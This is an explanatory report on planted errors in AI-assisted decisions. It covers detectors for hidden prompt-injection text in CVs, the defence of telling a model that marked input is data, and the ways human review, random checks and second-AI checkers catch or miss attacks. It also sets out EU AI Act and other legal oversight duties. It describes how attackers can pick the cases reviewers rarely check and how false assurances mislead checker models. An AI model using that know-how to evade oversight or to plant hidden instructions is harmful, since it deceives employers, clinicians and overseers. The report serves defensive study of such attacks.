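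|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

When both detectors flagged a CV, that was therefore very strong evidence of manipulation. Used alone, the rule-based detector was right in about 86% of the cases it flagged, and the image comparison in about 93%. The rule-based detector took 1.35 seconds and cost about $0.0001 per CV, while the image comparison took 25 seconds and cost $0.0134, so an employer could check every CV with the rule-based detector and run the image comparison only on those flagged.

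The number of CVs the detectors miss is less certain. A check of 100 unflagged CVs found no hidden instructions, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among unflagged CVs. That would be some 1,800 CVs, more than the detectors found. The actual number is probably much lower, but only a larger sample could show this.

General detectors for prompt injection did badly on the same kind of material. In a test set of 10,000 CVs with 100 known manipulations, two detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulations because they look for commands. A third found 87% but also flagged nearly every unmanipulated CV.

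An employer or conference could also give the model only an image of each page, so that it reads roughly what a person would. In Keuper's test, this kept the hidden text out. Visible words could still mislead a model, as the label in the skin images did. Converting a file to plain text is a poor substitute because it passes the hidden words on to the model, although it may also expose them to a person who looks.

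### Making the model ignore what it reads

Other defences are meant to limit the effect of hostile text that reaches the model. Barach's system puts the CV between markers and tells the model that everything inside them is data. It was tested on 104 documents with a simulated model, programmed to follow commands outside the markers and ignore those inside. Every attack worked without protection, 16.7% got through with filtering alone, and none worked with Barach's system. The test shows that the software puts text in the right place, but it doesn't show that a real language model would ignore commands inside the markers.

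A reviewing model can also be trained to resist hidden instructions. *SafeReview* (Xin, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write such instructions and another to give the same review with or without them. They report that the second model resists new attacks better than fixed defences do and keeps the ranking of papers more stable. A conference that runs its own AI reviewer could use such a model, but this would not protect against a human reviewer who secretly pastes a paper into an ordinary chatbot.

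Someone still has to decide what to do with a flagged file. Natalie Park, a recruiter quoted by The Star, rejects candidates when she finds hidden text, because she wants applicants to present themselves honestly. Rejecting them automatically would be riskier. About 14% of the CVs the rule-based detector flagged were false positives, often caused by decorative text or remnants of file conversion, and the applicants would not have known that anything was wrong. Recruiters could settle most of these cases quickly if they were shown the exact words the detector found.

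## Ways of organising human review that catch planted errors

Software can show a recruiter the exact words hidden in a CV, but most planted errors leave no such trace, so an organisation has to decide which cases people examine, what they see first, and what happens when they disagree with the AI. These choices can change the look rate (v), the catch rate (d) or both. Experiments on these choices used either errors the AI made by itself or errors that researchers inserted. The inserted errors are closer to an attack, but nobody had tailored them to get past a particular team of reviewers.

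### Judging the case before seeing the AI output

Reviewers can examine the evidence and record a decision before they see the AI's output. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that people think about the case.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting suggestions from a simulated AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The researchers made a quarter of the AI's suggestions wrong. Some participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. The table combines these three methods.

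| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing recovered nearly half of the accuracy people lost to wrong suggestions, and it did not reduce accuracy overall. But people still did much worse on meals with wrong suggestions than they would have without AI. They also found the forcing designs more complex, and people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more. The three forms did not differ reliably, so the experiment can't show that answering first is better than waiting.

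*Who Goes First?* (2022) found a smaller effect among professionals, using an AI system's ordinary errors. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96%. With so few readers, both gaps could be due to chance. Taken at face value, they favour judging first only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, or if its errors do unusual harm.

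The veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of the findings on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists revised towards the wrong advice about a third of the time (61 of 180 cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope). The 180 cases apparently include some that the radiologists had already misread, so they probably gave up correct readings at a higher rate.

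Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Judging first therefore raises v to 100% wherever staff follow the procedure, but d depends on what they do after seeing the AI disagree. An organisation can prevent staff from changing their first answer to match the AI's by locking it and sending disagreements to a colleague.

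The extra time needed depends on how many cases staff already review. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups, because they would have read every X-ray anyway. A fraud team that opens one case in ten would need about ten times as many hours to judge every case first.

### Slower and staged approval

Disabling the approval button for a short time gives reviewers a chance to examine each case but doesn't ensure that they do. The waiting condition in the meal experiment may have worked because participants had a picture to study and little else to do. A reviewer with a queue to clear might spend the delay on another task. At 1,000 cases a day, a 30-second delay on each would also add more than eight hours of waiting.

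Staged approval requires a second person to sign off on the most consequential cases, such as the largest payments. A second approver who sees the AI's output and a colleague's approval may be less inclined to check the case again. The extra stage is more likely to raise v if the approver has to record something found only in the original evidence, such as what the account holder said when phoned. This takes time in every such case, and attackers who learn the threshold for a second approval can stay below it.

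### What random checks can find

Random checks are harder for an attacker to avoid because software selects the cases regardless of their scores. A reviewer then decides each case from the original evidence without seeing the AI's output, which sets v to 100% for the selected cases. However, d remains low if the attacker has forged the evidence.

Suppose an organisation handles 1,000 cases a day, has time to check 100 fully, and receives five planted errors a day. Each case has a 10% chance of being checked, so the checked cases include an average of 0.5 planted errors a day. Over 20 days there are 100 planted errors, and the chance that at least one is in a checked case is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%.

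A reviewer can check a case that contains an error and still not recognise it. The table uses the earlier formula for sampling posts, 1 − (1 − q·d)ⁿ, with 10% of cases checked (q = 0.1).

| | Catch rate 0.9 | Catch rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught in 20 days, out of 100 | 9 | 3 |
| Chance of catching at least one in a day | 38% | 14% |
| Chance of catching at least one in five days | 91% | 53% |
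| Chance of catching at least one in 20 days | 99.99% | 95% |
| Average number missed before the first is caught | 10 | 32 |

Random checks thus stop few individual errors, but they are good at discovering a campaign. Even with a catch rate of 0.9, 91 of the 100 planted errors take effect. An attacker who needs to plant only one error has a 91% chance of getting it past the checks, or 97% if the catch rate is 0.3.

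To discover the attack, someone must also realise that an error was planted. Suppose the model makes ten ordinary errors a day and reviewers catch 90% of both ordinary and planted errors. In 20 days, they would catch about 180 ordinary errors alongside the nine planted ones. An organisation that corrected each error and moved on might never notice the attack. The clue would be something the planted errors share, such as a beneficiary, a clinic or a type of file.

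If staff become suspicious only after catching three similar errors, the chance of catching three within 20 days is 99.5% when reviewers catch 90% of errors, but 58% when they catch 30%. Staff can then search past cases for the same pattern if the organisation has kept the original evidence. This may let the organisation recover a payment, but it cannot undo an operation.

Reviewers could instead spend the same hours looking briefly at every case. If a brief look takes a tenth as long as a full check, those hours would allow full checks on only a tenth of cases. Assuming full checks catch 90% of the planted errors they cover, checking cases at random would stop 9% of all planted errors. Brief looks would do better if they caught more than 9%, which should be easy when the errors are obvious. But if reviewers wrongly suspected 2% of genuine cases, they would have about 20 more cases to investigate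 each day and no time left to do it. Brief looks suit errors that are obvious once someone looks, such as an undeserved AI score for a weak CV, while subtle errors need full checks.

### Blind second reading

In a blind second reading, another reviewer judges the same evidence without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. Together, the two reviewers catch more planted errors than one would alone if they tend to miss different ones.

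Some countries use two readers for breast screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes three ways to add AI to this arrangement. The AI can replace one of the two radiologists, sort examinations by expected risk, or advise a radiologist who is still deciding. If it replaces one radiologist, the other stays independent as long as they can't see the AI's result, but one fewer person checks each examination. Sorting examinations makes cancer more common in one list than in another, which may unconsciously change how readily radiologists report it. An attack that moved an examination showing cancer into the low-risk list would send it to a reader who expects to find almost no cancer.

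People who work independently won't necessarily notice different errors. In Berger and colleagues' data, which contained only ordinary errors, the second person rejected fewer than half of the AI's wrong answers when settling disagreements.

Second readings also take time that could go to other cases. If two readers each have an independent probability d of catching an error, at least one catches it with probability 2d − d². If they instead each read a different case containing an error, they catch 2d errors on average. In the 20-day example, reading 50 cases a day twice would catch about five planted errors at a d of 0.9, compared with nine for reading 100 cases a day once. At a d of 0.3, it would catch about 2.6, compared with three. A second reading therefore makes most sense where one missed error is unacceptable, such as before surgery, while single random checks make most sense where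 the aim is to discover a campaign.

### Test cases and reliance drills

Organisations can add test cases with known errors to the normal flow of work to see whether staff find them. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, software that adds pre-recorded images of weapons or bombs to X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022: *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*) explain that many countries require it, to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too much. They also warn that some projected images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

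Test cases may raise d by making errors less rare, since people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Five planted errors among 1,000 cases are 0.5% of the total. With 15 test cases added each day, planted errors and test cases together would make up about 2%. Test cases may also raise v, because staff know that even an uneventful hour could contain an error. But staff who learn to recognise the tests could become good at finding only the tests.

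Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar exercise for AI advice. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse to test whether the user rejects it. The organisation chooses an error that is significant but not too obvious, assesses the risk, and then runs the drill. Afterwards, it repairs any harm and helps those who accepted the error, starting with a simple warning and moving to a course if needed.

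A planted error can come from a person editing the output or from the model. In one example, researchers instructed GPT-4o mini to give a false answer with a convincing explanation. It attributed a heart sound to the wrong disorder, although it usually answered that question correctly.

Drills would let organisations measure v and d, which they seldom know. Suppose staff receive 100 inserted errors, open the original evidence in 40 cases and reject the error in 30 of those. Then v, the share of cases in which they open the evidence, is 0.4, and d, the share of those in which they reject the error, is 0.75. The product is 0.3, with a 95% range of roughly 0.22 to 0.40. If staff had opened the evidence in all 100 cases and still rejected only 30 errors, reminders to check would be useless and the organisation would need better evidence.

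The result applies only to the kind of error tested. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the user would solve better alone. A convincingly forged scan might deceive a radiologist with or without AI, so a drill built on that definition would leave out one of the most dangerous attacks. To measure its security, an organisation would have to include such cases and accept that many competent staff will fail them.

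Hunter and colleagues compare drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. They expect drills to cause some of the same problems, such as making staff anxious about being tricked, too suspicious of good advice, or inclined to turn to unmonitored AI tools. Because a drill during an emergency could injure someone, they suggest that managers schedule drills around emergencies or let some doctors suspend all drills. In nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment.

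No published trials appear to show that reliance drills make staff better at catching later errors. The 2024 paper proposes the drills and gives a hypothetical medical example. Experiments with inserted errors resemble a single drill, but they measure how people respond during the experiment, not whether they improve afterwards.

### Training, warnings and the cost of suspicion

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, found that wrong advice could still mislead doctors who had completed a 20-hour course covering the critical evaluation of AI output. The 44 participants, all recruited in Pakistan, diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

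Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. If the averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the group with flawed advice scored about 62% on the three cases with errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the course helped, if at all.

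Skill in the task may protect people more than a course about AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found that more radiological training reduced the odds of automation bias to about a tenth. The estimate is rough because the study was small and used written cases instead of images.

Warnings had mixed results in the experiments described earlier. They did little to help the prescribing students or the radiologists looking for removed cancers, and people who learned that their AI was overconfident also rejected more of its correct advice.

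When attacks are rare, extra suspicion falls mostly on genuine cases. Suppose training raises the catch rate in the budget example from 0.3 to 0.6, but also raises the share of genuine cases that reviewers suspect from 2% to 5%. The 100 daily checks would then catch 0.15 more planted errors on average and raise about three more false suspicions, or 20 for each additional catch. That could be worthwhile if a false suspicion leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a biopsy or a frozen account. A specific warning ("compare the nodule with last year's scan") should do less harm than a general one, because it gives the reviewer a way to clear a genuine case.

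On-screen warnings also take time. AuntMinnie reports that in the eye-tracking study of mammography, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no AI prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

### Putting independent evidence within reach

Easy access to independent evidence can raise both v and d. If a patient's earlier scans open beside the new one, or a payment record includes a phone number the bank has held for years, reviewers are more likely to look and more likely to find something that contradicts the AI.

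The effort of checking seems to matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The same probably applies to other evidence. For example, a reviewer who has to request a scan from another hospital may form a view without it.

Some checks need almost no human effort, such as verifying the signature on a medical image or the authentication code in a satellite signal. The rest require money to connect records and time to read them, but connecting records can also shorten each full check. If retrieving files takes half the time of a check, automatic retrieval would let the staff in the budget example check 200 cases a day instead of 100, doubling the number of planted errors they encounter.

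The connection must not let the attacker alter both sources. A copy of an earlier scan is independent only as long as someone who can change today's scan can't also change the copy.

### A second AI as the checker

A second AI system could examine all 1,000 cases every day without getting tired, but it is less certain to question what it is given. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested language models that audit code for security flaws using notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. They ran 16,572 audits across 11 model configurations, using pairs of functions from before and after a security fix.

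The researchers falsified some of the notes, either claiming that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or claiming that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). They left the code unchanged, so a model could refute either claim by reading it. The table shows results for one model, deepseek-chat.

| | With true notes | With false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions detected (false assurance) | 75% | 64% |
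| Fixed functions cleared (false alarm) | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss more flaws, but false alarms improved its accuracy, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. In its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Across all the models, false assurances reduced detection by up to 19 percentage points, and false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Some models that flagged nearly everything were hardly affected.

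For deepseek-chat, the problem was mainly v. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The mammography readers showed a similar imbalance, in that the AI's misses harmed their performance but its false alarms did not. An attacker facing either kind of reviewer would do better to hide a problem than to invent one.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. An instruction to treat the assurances as claims to verify raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions. In new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Having the models judge the code before they saw the notes also did little against false assurances.

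Verifying the claims in a separate step worked better. One call to the model checked each claim against the code, and a second call audited the function with the refuted claims marked. In a test on new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's detection rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

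The method doubles the number of calls, and the checker can also reject true claims. When asked to verify claims, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns, though only 2% of its true assurances. A system that discarded every rejected concern would lose many real warnings.

These models could refute false notes because they had the original code. A second AI that reads the same forged scan, or the same CV with hidden commands, has no reliable source to check it against. Two models can also share a weakness, so attackers could develop altered medical images on one model and use them against another.

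Tests on ordinary cases would not reveal how often attacks designed for one model also deceive a second model that checks its work. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that an AI judge closely matched physicians' evaluations of answers to patients' questions, but warns that using one AI to evaluate another may introduce correlated errors. Suppose the second model errs independently on 5% of ordinary cases, so it catches 95% of the first model's ordinary errors. If 80% of attacks designed for the first model also deceive the second, it catches only 20% of planted errors.

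Even that would stop 20 of the 100 planted errors in the budget example over 20 days, more than twice as many as the random human checks. But if the second AI also flagged 5% of the genuine cases, it would send staff about 50 of them a day, half of what they have time to check.

People may also look less often once two systems agree. Suppose reviewers with one AI look at 30% of cases and catch 90% of the planted errors in those cases, so 73% of planted errors survive. A second AI stops 20% of planted errors, but because it agrees with the first AI on the rest, reviewers look at only 10% of those. The share that survives is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9), or 72.8%, almost the same as with one AI. To prevent this, the organisation would have to keep drawing random cases for full human checks, including cases on which both systems agree.

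## Legal duties of human oversight

Some laws require organisations to have a person review an AI system's output. The most detailed of these is the EU AI Act of 2024. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which include software for filtering job applications and reading medical images. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, and Article 15, the only one of the two to mention attacks, requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

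### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, rather than on the person who reviews the output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

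Article 14 also names automation bias and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output. This duty concerns only awareness, since the article sets no minimum look rate (v) or catch rate (d). A hospital could warn every radiologist about automation bias and still find that they followed wrong advice, as the prescribing students did.

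Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see difficulties in enforcing such a duty and argue that a rule aimed at providers does too little about the setting in which people use a system. A provider can add a warning to the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans each radiologist reads in an hour.

The Act also originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, relaxed this duty to taking measures that support the development of AI literacy. Organisations no longer have to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

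The strictest rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to an explanatory recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two work. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers accepted 25% of mismatched pairs that had been labelled "same person". If two such reviewers erred independently, both would accept a false match about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25). If the same lookalikes fooled both reviewers, or the second simply followed the first, the rate could be as high as 25%, no better than with one reviewer.

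The rule covers only action taken on a match. Nobody has to check when the system fails to recognise someone on a watchlist, which is the error that person would want to cause. The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do serious harm in these settings.

### What Article 15 requires

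The European Commission's *Article 15* deals with ordinary errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to ordinary errors, through "technical and organisational measures". It also requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's outputs. Where appropriate, developers must guard against threats including tampered training data and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes non-adversarial causes of error, such as data unlike those the model learned from, from adversarial ones.

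The Act therefore addresses planted errors, but only as an engineering problem. The paragraph on attacks refers only to technical solutions and doesn't require that a reviewer be able to notice a successful attack. Providers must also declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't require that figure to reflect performance under attack.

Who counts as an attacker is also uncertain. The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That plainly includes an intruder who alters scans in a hospital's archive. It may not include a clinic that alters its own images before billing an insurer, or an applicant who hides commands in a CV they were invited to upload. The list of measures is broader, because it refers to deceptive inputs without specifying who supplies them.

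### How a system can satisfy one article and fail the other

Under Article 14, oversight should reduce in particular the risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. It should therefore catch attacks that the measures under Article 15 fail to stop. In the formula s(1 − v·d), Article 15 concerns s, while Article 14 concerns v and d.

Human review is weaker against an attacker who has planned for it. Suppose attacks fool a model 10% of the time in tests, and staff stop 60% of its ordinary errors. If staff stopped the errors caused by attacks at the same rate, 4% of attacks would take effect. But if the attacker chooses cases that staff rarely check, and staff stop only 15% of those errors, 8.5% would take effect. A provider that tested the model against attacks and the staff against ordinary errors would miss this difference, because neither test exposes a reviewer to an attack.

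A system could also satisfy one duty without satisfying the other. A diagnostic system with clear instructions, trained radiologists and an override button could satisfy Article 14 even if a faint perturbation of the scan reversed its diagnosis. A hiring model that resists every known attack could satisfy Article 15, but its ordinary errors would go uncorrected if the recruiter approved its rankings without opening a CV.

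A forged tumour could harm a patient even if the provider had complied with both articles. The model would correctly describe the image it received, so it would arguably have made no mistake, and the forgery could deceive the radiologist too. The defences belong in the scanner and the archive, which may not be part of the AI system.

### Which systems are covered, and from when

The Act counts a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, or if it is one of certain products that need an outside assessment before sale, or a safety component of one. Several of the systems most exposed to planted errors are in neither group.

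| Use of AI | Do Articles 14 and 15 apply? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering job applications | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the list exempts it | n/a |
| Confirming that a traveller matches a passport | No, the list exempts identity verification | n/a |
| Reading medical images | Yes, if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
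| Steering a car | Not directly, because vehicle law applies instead | n/a |

As of December 2026, therefore, neither article binds anyone yet. The original date for the listed uses was 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed it because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities in time.

Many systems will remain exempt after the new dates. The Act will apply to a system already on the market only if the provider significantly changes its design. The European Union has clarified that a provider may even keep selling new units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic, however, could use an old diagnostic model indefinitely without either article applying, even though attackers have had the most time to study old models.

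The duties could also shrink for some products. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other EU product laws already provide equal or better protection, so that parts of the Act, including Articles 14 and 15, need not apply. The amendment forbids any reduction in overall protection. For a medical device, the outcome will depend largely on whether the Commission treats general rules on safe design as equivalent to a specific duty to counter over-reliance.

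A high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, will count as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it will protect against deceptive inputs only if assessments under the general law test for them thoroughly.

### The unfinished technical standards

Both articles use general terms such as "appropriate", which technical standards are supposed to turn into testable requirements. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal), the law presumes that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers.

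The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers how a provider organises its work but not how well a reviewer catches errors.

The standards on human oversight and cybersecurity were still under development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German deadlines for public comment as 15 July for the cybersecurity draft and 7 October for the oversight draft. The scope of the cybersecurity draft includes adversarial examples and both organisational and technical solutions, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The draft could therefore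 fill part of the gap in Article 15.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggests that the oversight draft goes well beyond the wording of Article 14. It has a clause on testing for automation bias, not just on awareness of it. Other clauses cover the time available to react, overloaded staff and cases where a person can't intervene in real time. For biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms to keep reviewers independent, which would address the main doubt about the two-person rule. None of its headings mentions errors caused deliberately.

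Experts who noticed this omission might have to wait until a later edition for a correction. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the European standards bodies may publish a draft without a final vote if the consultation goes well, in which case they will address the comments in the next version. They call this measure exceptional and temporary.

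### Human intervention under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but people can then usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. Guidelines from European data protection authorities reject this and require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a credit score, producing that score can itself be an automated decision,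 even if the lender formally makes the final decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR helps only against planted errors that harm the person being judged. An applicant rejected by a manipulated model could ask for a human decision, but a fraudster whose loan it approved would not. An applicant who lost a place on a shortlist because someone else hid text in their application could in theory object, but would probably never find out.

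### Clinical software that doctors can review

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device in the United States if it lets them "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The software must not be intended as their primary basis for decisions about individual patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this test in guidance revised in January 2026.

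The test concerns what a clinician can do, so a tool could meet it by showing all its reasoning to doctors who never read it. The basis for a recommendation may also not be independent evidence. If someone falsified a laboratory result, a doctor could review the software's logic, find it sound and still reach the wrong conclusion.

American law requires manufacturers to address cybersecurity when they seek approval for connected medical devices, but exempt software doesn't count as a device and skips that process. A doctor's ability to check the output thus replaces an official check for weaknesses that could make the output wrong. Other security laws may still apply to the hospital. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so an AI tool for mammography is still a device.

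### The duty to keep a lookout at sea

A much older approach requires people to use particular kinds of evidence. Rule 5 of the international collision regulations of 1972 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Rule 7 forbids assumptions based on "scanty information". A lookout's eyes and ears provide evidence that a false satellite signal can't alter, although neither rule mentions attackers.

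The lookout rule in the collision regulations is closer to a duty to consult independent evidence than anything in Article 14. It is also easier to enforce, since an investigator can ask whether anyone was looking out of the window. But the rule doesn't ensure that officers act on what a lookout reports. The *Royal Majesty* ran aground although its lookouts had reported warning signs. The regulations are also aimed at collisions, so other watchkeeping rules cover most of the danger of running aground.

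### The criticism that overseers can't do what the law asks

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they rest on the false assumption that people can correct an algorithm's errors. Research suggests that people are mostly unable to do so. Such policies can then make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before they use the algorithm.

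The evidence for this argument concerns ordinary errors. Planted errors strengthen the argument because an attacker can choose the cases people handle worst. But they also show its limits, since people may easily catch an attack when the evidence is intact and they look at it. For example, stickers on a stop sign can confuse a self-driving car without confusing a person.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A planted error could make a doctor more likely to take the blame, because the attacker may be unknown and the altered file may look normal, while the record contains the name of the doctor who signed the report.

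Blaming the reviewer can be fair, however. If the allegations in the Kentucky face-recognition case are true, the detective could have looked for evidence that the suspect had been at the bank. A radiologist deceived by a forged scan may have had no similar way to check. A fair test is whether a competent person could have caught the error with the evidence, time and authority the employer provided. Accident investigators already look beyond individuals in this way, as they did after the *Marco Polo* grounding.

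The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, shares some of these concerns. It warns that adding a person doesn't by itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025). It attributes many failures to poor implementation or to a lack of control over the system. That leaves room for improvement, whereas Green's argument implies that many oversight duties require something people can't do.

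### Recent evidence from work with AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI. The participants held the kind of job that Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers, though no attacker had caused the bias in this study.

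In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that using AI can weaken the skills that oversight requires. They apply this to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human involvement. An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions and judge their safety at the same time, often faster than anyone can read the agent's output. They describe experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. An attacker who could influence the plan or the tests could exploit these habits.

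The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues relies partly on developers' own accounts and doesn't establish how much skill people lose or how quickly. But it raises a problem for any law that relies on an overseer's competence, because someone who was competent when appointed may be less so after two years of approving good outputs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their skills, none of which Article 14 explicitly requires.

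### What oversight can provide besides error correction

The strongest defence of human oversight is that it serves purposes besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several roles a person can play in an automated decision, including correcting mistakes, justifying the decision, taking responsibility for it, slowing the process down and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. They criticise lawmakers for adding a human without deciding which role that human should fill.

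Only the corrective role depends directly on v and d. A benefits officer who rarely spots a wrong score may still explain a refusal, consider a family emergency the form had no space for, and hear an appeal. These are good reasons to keep the officer, but they don't justify weaker security for the model. An organisation that cites accountability as the purpose of oversight should not also count the officer as a defence against attacks unless it has measured how many attacks the officer stops.

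Institutions can make that measurement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an override button exists and that staff have attended a course, but only an experiment can show whether they press the button when the output is wrong. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published paragraph-by-paragraph guidance on Article 14, which helps a provider prepare but can't replace such an experiment.

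A provider can test its product on volunteers before selling it, but the result may not hold in a hospital with twice the workload, so the deployer would have to repeat the test with its own staff. If regulators required overseers to catch a minimum share of errors, organisations might choose easy errors for the test. An independent body would therefore have to select the cases and include some that imitate attacks.

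### Protecting oversight itself

Ditz and colleagues, who include staff of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, argue that oversight itself needs protection from attack. They describe general defences such as encrypting communications, monitoring networks for intruders, keeping track of software components, auditing systems and training staff. They also regard user reports as an important signal for overseers. A patient who knows that a diagnosis can't be right may have evidence that the hospital's software lacks, but that evidence helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

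Article 15 covers these defences only in part. Its resilience requirement applies to the AI system as a product, not to the human overseers or any separate software the deployer runs for them. Ditz and colleagues also mention red teaming, in which testers simulate attacks on every component of a system. If the testers sent altered inputs through the model to the staff who normally review its output, one exercise would test how well the measures under both articles worked together.
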